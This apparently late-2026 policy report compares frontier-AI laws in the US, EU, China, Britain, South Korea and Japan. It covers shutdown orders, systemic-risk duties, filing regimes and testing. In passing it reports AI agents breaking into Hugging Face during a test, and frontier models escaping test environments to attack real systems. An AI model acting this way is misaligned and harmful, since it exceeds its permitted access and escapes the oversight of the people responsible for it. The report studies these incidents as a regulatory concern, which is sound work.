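An order could stop a launch planned for the following week. But this power is weaker than licensing, because the developer could release the model unless the secretary acted and could defend the decision. The registration rule doesn't change this. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before operating a frontier model, but the bill gives officials no standard for rejecting a statement.

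The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so courts would have to decide whether the harm itself must be close or only the danger of it. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, and would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model.

### Section 9(b) and the November rewrite

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. General laws would still apply, as would protections for minors and rules for people who deploy or use AI. The official summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. A state attorney general might argue that an obligation in force since January 2026 isn't "new", so it would help if the sponsors settled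 this in the text.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces this clause with floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The federal 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. Laws are harder to compare when the state's is stricter in one respect and looser in another, and someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses. New York, for instance, can fine a repeat offender $3 million per violation, three times the federal maximum, but the federal fine grows every day.

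Trahan's version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By the start of December, Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and Trahan hadn't released the full text. She may go ahead without him. A federal floor would address the safety groups' main complaint, but industry would lose much of what it wanted from a federal law because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

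### Rival bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that companies would have to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems, and that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. On that description, the Secretary could act only after harm has occurred, while the FRONTIER Act allows an order before then. The Kill Switch Act's advantage is its capability requirement, since a shutdown order is worth little if the developer can't carry it out. The FRONTIER Act has no equally direct requirement. However, developers can't build this capability for models whose weights they have published, because they don't control the copies other people run.

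A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate dangers such as loss of control. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, but Congress would have to approve any change to the definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence.

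Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill in November. Like the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act, it has sponsors from both parties, but it is at an earlier stage and has no operative clauses. None of these proposals was law in early December. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

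### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their congressional vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

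The exit poll is weaker evidence about frontier safety than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centres. A voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of engineered pandemics would have given the same answer. Hendrix cites a more direct Annenberg survey from earlier in the year, which found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. That still doesn't show whether people want audits, licences or something else.

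A bill needs President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. With every member voting, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republican senators just to get past a filibuster. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that House speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police". Two weeks later Trump signed the Accord, which suggests that he will accept oversight that companies agree to. A bill that made the Accord's auditors a legal requirement would probably have a better chance with him than one that let states go further.

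From January, the new majority can do some things without Trump. Its committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena documents, including, in principle, the confidential review framework. It can also refuse to pass preemption, so another attempt like the one in July 2025 would have little chance of succeeding. And it can attach provisions to spending or defence bills that Trump would find hard to veto, although he can bargain over those too.

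Democrats haven't yet decided who will lead the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer was re-elected Democratic leader on 1 December, defeating a challenger who had backed a joint committee. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write bills. At a panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal AI law within a year, and CCIA's president doubted that any law would be comprehensive.

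States may act first. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, four months after the White House letter. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session, and Utah lawmakers are considering whether to require independent audits.

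## What does the European Union require?

The European Union already imposes binding safety duties on developers of frontier models, of the kind Congress is still debating. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A developer must assess its model, reduce the dangers it finds and report to the Commission's AI Office, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply.

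*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid system in which the Commission and the member states share enforcement. National authorities police most uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. The AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that such software may run on.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Its developer must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers risks specific to the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market, either because the models are widely used or because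 they could harm health, security, rights or society. Almost any serious danger could fit this definition, so the classification procedure matters more.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include test results, the quality of the training data and the number of business users.

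Designation partly solves the problem of efficient models that fall below a compute threshold. For example, the Commission could designate DeepSeek V4 Pro if that model's total training compute turned out to be below 10^25. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The American FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

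Article 52 lets a developer argue, when it notifies the Commission, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

Article 55 imposes four duties, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* also sets out. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the computers that hold it from attack. The article doesn't name specific tests or set a limit on acceptable risk.

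### One model from training to release

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies most of the missing detail. It is voluntary and helps developers show they are obeying the Act. Its safety and security commitments, ten in all, are based on the four duties.

Suppose a company decides on 1 March 2027 to train its first model of this size, with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data. By the usual rule of thumb:

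6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The company knows from its plan that the model will exceed the threshold, so it has two weeks, until 15 March, to notify the Commission, even if training has not begun.

The company has four more weeks to complete a safety and security framework, and must finish it no later than two weeks before release. The framework divides each risk into tiers, one of which might be "gives a beginner real help with a known pathogen". The company explains which protections each tier would require and states how much overall risk it will accept. It also decides when during training its staff will run quick tests. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework but doesn't approve it, so the company largely sets its own standard for acceptable risk.

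**The risk assessment.** Before release the company must carry out a full assessment. The Code names four risks that it always has to cover:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Under the Code, the company has to test the model for each listed risk, work out how harm could come about, and estimate its likelihood and severity. It also has to look for risks that aren't on the list. By comparison, the American review scheme of June 2026 tests only for cyber capabilities.

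If the tests show that the model helps beginners with pathogens, the company has to add protections and assess the model again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages as examples of such protections. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories base their "go/no-go decisions" on whether they judge the remaining risk acceptable. A signatory would break the Code by releasing a model whose risk it had found unacceptable, but the company itself makes that finding.

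**Outside evaluation.** The company must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless it has shown that the model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or has made a reasonable effort to find evaluators and found nobody suitable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access evaluators might get, including the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and versions with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. It doesn't specify what "adequate" access means for a given test, and companies have usually given outside evaluators limited access and little time. The exception for a failed search could become important because few organisations can do this work.

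The company must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts the model on the EU market, and the AI Office should have the report by then. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the protections, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, comment on it or read it before the launch. The Code also lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends a shorter interim version straight away, so officials may not see the complete evidence until three weeks after the launch.

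After releasing a model, the company has to keep monitoring it. If the model is among the company's most capable, the company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, so the first update would be due by 1 April 2028. If a change undermines the original safety argument, the company must update the report before releasing the change. According to the law firm BCLP, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

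### Who signed, and what a refusal changes

About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, were among the first to sign the Code (Euronews, 2025). Anthropic also signed. The European Commission's list of signatories includes no Chinese developers. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

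Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta still has to obey the Act, but it can't point to the Code as evidence that it does. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) calls this a loss of legal certainty. Refusing could also lead to a larger fine, because the Commission has to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets one. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

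Meta's complaint is strongest on outside evaluation. Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, and recital 114 of the Act mentions internal testing as an option. The firm duty to use independent evaluators comes from the Code. Yet ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the AI Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use independent evaluators. No court has ruled on this. If she is right, Meta gains little on this point by refusing to sign the Code, but if she isn't, a developer outside the Code could rely entirely on its own testers.

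### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, the AI Office can examine the model itself if the answers are insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, but it must first consult a board of member-state representatives. CAISI, by contrast, tests American models only when developers agree.

The Commission set out the details of these examinations in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the examiners do, which keeps the test questions out of the next model's training data. The Commission may appoint outside experts, and must consider whether they have had contracts with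 AI developers in at least the past 12 months. The regulation doesn't bar experts who have had such contracts, perhaps because many of the people qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat this condition, though these measures are harsher. A court would probably still expect good evidence before upholding them.

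Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply with these requests. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, lower or raise the fine.

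The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available", if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act. This power resembles the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act more than a licence.

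A developer might challenge this power in court. As its legal basis, the regulation cites in particular two articles of the AI Act that let the Commission set arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, but neither article mentions emergency bans. The Commission could answer that a ban lasting a few weeks only protects its power to restrict a model under Article 93, but the ban would be less open to challenge if the Act explicitly allowed it.

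### What the Commission has done so far

For the first year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explained their methods and officials suggested improvements. The European Commission still describes these as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

The Commission first used those powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq distinguishes two sets of requests that press reports often treat as one. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more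 than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or joined the informal dialogues.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system, although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 101 contains no such exception for general-purpose models, so a developer that ignored one of the August letters would have taken a considerable risk. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

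The break-ins by AI agents that summer sharpened the Commission's language. On 11 September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

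On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, a shorter reporting deadline won't help much, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

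These incidents also raise the question of how far the Act applies before release. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 partly supports her, because it includes risks from a model's development. Her argument is harder to make for a model that a company uses only in-house and never sells in Europe.

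By early December the Commission had not announced any fine, compulsory evaluation or recall of a frontier model. Four months is a short time for an EU investigation, so this isn't yet evidence that the Commission won't use these powers. Virkkunen said the first step is always to ask for information and that formal investigations could follow.

### What the Omnibus changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission gained its new powers. It mainly postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law also reduces paperwork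 for small and medium-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Omnibus did not change the core rules for frontier models. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act shows no amendments to the articles on classification, notification, evaluations, market restrictions or fines. A frontier developer gets extra time only for products that count as high-risk systems, such as a hiring tool built on its model.

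The Omnibus added one prohibition, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine for a product that makes such images is therefore more than twice the maximum for failing to control a catastrophic risk.

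### The AI Office's capacity and its critics

In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. The office also funds research and promotes the use of AI, so only some of them supervise frontier models. Those who do must now handle the August replies, a report for every major release, updates every six months and any incidents. The scientific panel can help, but its members have other jobs.

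Industry critics such as Meta object mainly to uncertainty and to duties that they say aren't in the Act. Critics on the other side object that developers set their own standard for acceptable risk and then judge whether they have met it. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, and warns that competition may push companies to release products they haven't tested enough. The Code doesn't require officials to read a model report before launch, but her warning is a good reason for them to do so.

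CSET is more favourable, judging that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it. That seems fair for the developers that signed, because before the Code no major frontier developer had a legal reason to assess all four risks the Code names and show a regulator the unredacted results.

The public sees at most summaries of the full reports that the AI Office receives. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build products on someone else's model, and these companies may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

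The Commission cannot enforce the rules against models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 until August 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. GPT-5 does not get this extra time because OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, five days after the cutoff.

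## What do China, Britain, South Korea and Japan require?

In China, a company can't offer a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator has accepted its filing, whereas a developer in the EU can launch a frontier model before officials have read its report. This brings China closer to licensing than any other country with frontier developers. But the Chinese test is mostly about political and social content, and officials learn little from it about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Britain, South Korea and Japan let developers launch without waiting for officials, and of the three, only South Korea has written safety duties for the largest models into law.

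### How a Chinese service gets its filing number

The requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the procedure. It applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any chatbot open to the public. The law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that China had similar requirements before ChatGPT. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that pick the next video in a feed, made providers of services fitting the same description file their algorithms and assess their safety.

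A company goes through four steps:

1. It assesses its own training data, model and safeguards, normally against a national standard, and writes a report. An earlier version of that standard, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, instructs providers to hand in the report with their filing.
2. It applies to the cyberspace office of its province or city. The papers include the report, the keywords it blocks and the questions it used to test the model.
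3. Local officials check the papers and try out the model, then pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which can test the model again.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name and number. The product must then display which model it uses and that model's number.

An app that only calls somebody else's filed model takes a shorter route and registers with the local office.

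Filing in China works as a form of permission, because a company that launches without a filing number is breaking the rules and can lose its place in the app stores. Officials also coach applicants. In February 2026 Beijing's city government announced that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is still a long wait, because a model can lose its lead in less time.

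CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) records that companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps by 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435. Companies therefore added 497 filings in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. These figures count services and apps, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) points out. They include only successful filings and registrations, so they can't be used to calculate how often officials reject a service.

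There is better evidence that the regulator acts against products already on the market. In July 2026 it reported that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The product count covers all kinds of breaches, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing.

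### The test questions and the pass marks

China's current standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and better known as GB/T 45654. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power and including harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields like medicine.

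The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week. An assessor then runs these checks:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
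| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

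The requirement in the last row is meant to prevent developers from making a model politically safe by training it to refuse every question about China. The standard calls for a separate bank of acceptable questions on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, and a model fails if it refuses more than one in twenty. The model therefore has to discuss these subjects while staying within the official limits.

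The 90% pass mark allows a model to give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and the standard pools all 31 risks into one score. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, it makes up only 2.5% of the test, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still pass comfortably. That may be tolerable for rude remarks about someone's profession, but it would not be an adequate test of whether a model gives out nerve gas recipes.

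The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, so a company could in theory satisfy the Interim Measures another way. Few have reason to, since officials use this standard to handle filings. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft it, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, which published the English translation in May 2026, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

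### Does any of this reach catastrophic risk?

The 31 risks don't explicitly include biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks or loss of control over a model, all of which the EU's Code of Practice always requires developers to assess. An official could still fail a model for giving a bomb recipe, because the first group of risks includes national security and any content that the law prohibits. But such a test judges single answers, so it wouldn't show whether a model can guide someone through a long series of harmless-looking laboratory steps, or what the model does when it has access to a computer.

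Under the standard's more technical rules, developers must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and reassess safety after every major update.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework goes much further in describing the dangers. Its second version, released in September 2025, covers knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance, so companies don't have to pass a test based on it before launch and can't be fined for ignoring it.

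In 2026 China moved some of these concerns closer to law. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, commits the state to stronger monitoring and supervision of AI risks but doesn't give developers a specific test to run. In May the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The policy calls for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and for users to keep the final decision, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems needed particular vigilance.

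China has started to draft a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which may matter more than the voluntary GB/T 45654. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Tribune. Whether it covers catastrophic risk will depend on its tests. If they resemble the present ones and have agents answer a list of forbidden questions, they will miss most of what worries Wang.

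In April, five Chinese departments issued narrower measures on services that imitate a human companion. The measures, in force since July, require security at every stage from launch to shutdown (*State Internet Information Office and four other departments*, from GMT8 Press (2026)). China's economic planner wants to speed up work on a general AI law, which the country has discussed for years but still doesn't have.

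**Use inside the company.** The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore run its strongest model in-house for a year and have it write code for its successor without filing anything. Anthropic has suggested putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but Beijing has not proposed this. Wang's warning was about this stage, since a model that breaks out of a test environment usually has no public users yet. The existing rules give his agency little authority until the company decides to launch the model.

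### Released weights and the export rules

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights. A rule about services misses much of what they release, because posting weights on a download site doesn't clearly count as offering a service to the Chinese public. If a second company downloads the weights and builds a chatbot for Chinese users, that company has to file, and the regulator can test the chatbot, but it has no such opportunity when someone downloads the same weights in Brazil.

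On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed using export controls as another way to regulate model weights. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies must already register exports of these technologies in advance, but the bans and licences were still in draft a month later, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

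The draft would control the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on some public measure. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports Epoch AI's estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by late October and only four had reached the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below both. It could easily qualify through its ranking, however, because a model would only need a top-ten place in one category, which might be as narrow as training efficiency. The draft doesn't specify which rankings count.

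Exceptions remove most of the force of what looks like a licence requirement for publishing frontier weights. A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that companies that open-source AI technology would get licences automatically, almost as soon as they report the release. The controls also don't cover anything already public, or access through an app or an API, where the weights stay on the developer's machines. With automatic licences, the government would learn what a company is about to publish, but without an examination the process wouldn't stop the release of a dangerous model. According to ChinaTalk, developers have an incentive to release their largest models before the rules become final.

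A few entries are plainly about danger. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson said such restrictions should keep AI under human control and out of the hands of hostile groups. But ChinaTalk considers the entry on frontier models mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The entry's design fits that view, because an export rule governs what leaves China and would not stop a company from using a dangerous model at home.

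### Britain tests by invitation

Britain has no law that requires a frontier developer to test a model or show it to anyone. Its main instrument is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which its staff describe as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It isn't a regulator. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test their models before release. The institute has since worked out access with each company, but a developer can still legally refuse or send a model two days before launch.

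The institute has used this access more openly than its American counterpart. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes its first public overview, which draws on two years of tests in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. These tests cover a wider range than the cyber tests in the American order or the content tests in the Chinese standard. The institute also doesn't need permission to test models whose developers publish the weights, and it has tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

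Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. A separate £27 million, announced in February 2026 for the institute's Alignment Project, comes from a coalition of funders. It goes to outside researchers who work on keeping AI systems under control, so it doesn't pay for more testing of new models.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July, the new government's first legislative programme repeated the idea in vaguer words. More than two years later there was still no bill, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 didn't list one. A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator, but ministers don't have to accept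 its recommendations.

When an MP asked in February 2026 whether current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the institute's work with companies and the security services (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). His answer fairly describes who studies the risk, but the institute can't delay a launch, whatever it finds.

There is a decent argument for keeping the current arrangement. Almost all the important models come from American companies, which cooperate partly because the institute is useful to them, and a legal duty might turn a technical exchange into a negotiation between lawyers. But this argument holds only if companies keep cooperating when the institute's findings would cost them money. A short law could keep the arrangement and add a duty to provide access by a fixed date, which is much less than the committee wants.

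### South Korea has duties and small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it promotes the AI industry or covers "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring, but Article 32 is about frontier systems. It applies to systems above a compute threshold, which the government's decree sets at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's. The decree covers only systems that are also among the most advanced and pose a broad and serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights. Few systems will meet all these conditions at first, and probably no Korean ones will.

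A company with such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties start earlier than those in the Chinese rules, which apply only once a system is offered to the public. But unlike the EU's Code, the Korean Act doesn't name particular dangers, and the company doesn't need the ministry's approval before it releases the system.

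If the ministry suspects a breach, its officials can demand documents and inspect the company's premises. They can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. The maximum fine for ignoring that order is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is less than a frontier developer spends on a few minutes of a large training run. California can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The ministry also gave companies a grace period of at least a year, during which it won't impose fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death. The earliest it could fine a company is therefore late January 2027. Foreign companies above certain sizes, such as those with a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative.

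The fine is small, so the order matters far more. A large foreign company won't want to defy a government in a market where it has millions of customers and sells to banks and hospitals. As with the American review scheme, that pressure would have little effect on a developer that publishes its model weights abroad and has no office in South Korea.

### Japan asks for cooperation

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law set up an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister and required it to write a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. The law has no compute threshold, no list of frontier developers and no fines.

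In Japan, businesses that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, but they face no penalty if they don't. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Japan's AI safety institute, founded in February 2024, writes guides for evaluating models and can test a model only if the developer agrees.

Officials used this approach in January 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office asked the company behind X to improve its safeguards after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. The company has millions of Japanese users, which gives it a reason to take a public request from the government seriously. Other laws, such as those on defamation and privacy, also apply to such images. But the Cabinet Office was responding to visible harm that had already happened. Nobody outside the company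 can see a model's ability to design a pathogen until somebody tests for it, and Japanese law doesn't require such tests.

### Who must test, who may examine and who may refuse

| | Who must test before release | Who may examine the model | Who may refuse the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The provider of a public service, mostly for content | The local and national internet regulators | The internet regulator, by not accepting the filing |
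| Britain | Nobody | UK AISI, if the developer agrees or has published the weights | Nobody |
| South Korea | The developer of a system above 10^26 FLOP that meets the extra conditions | The science ministry, if it suspects a breach | Nobody in advance; the ministry can order a company to stop a violation |
| Japan | Nobody | The safety institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody |

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to sell access to it in China, Britain, South Korea and Japan next spring. The model's answers are polite and politically careful, but they can guide a biology student through most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus.

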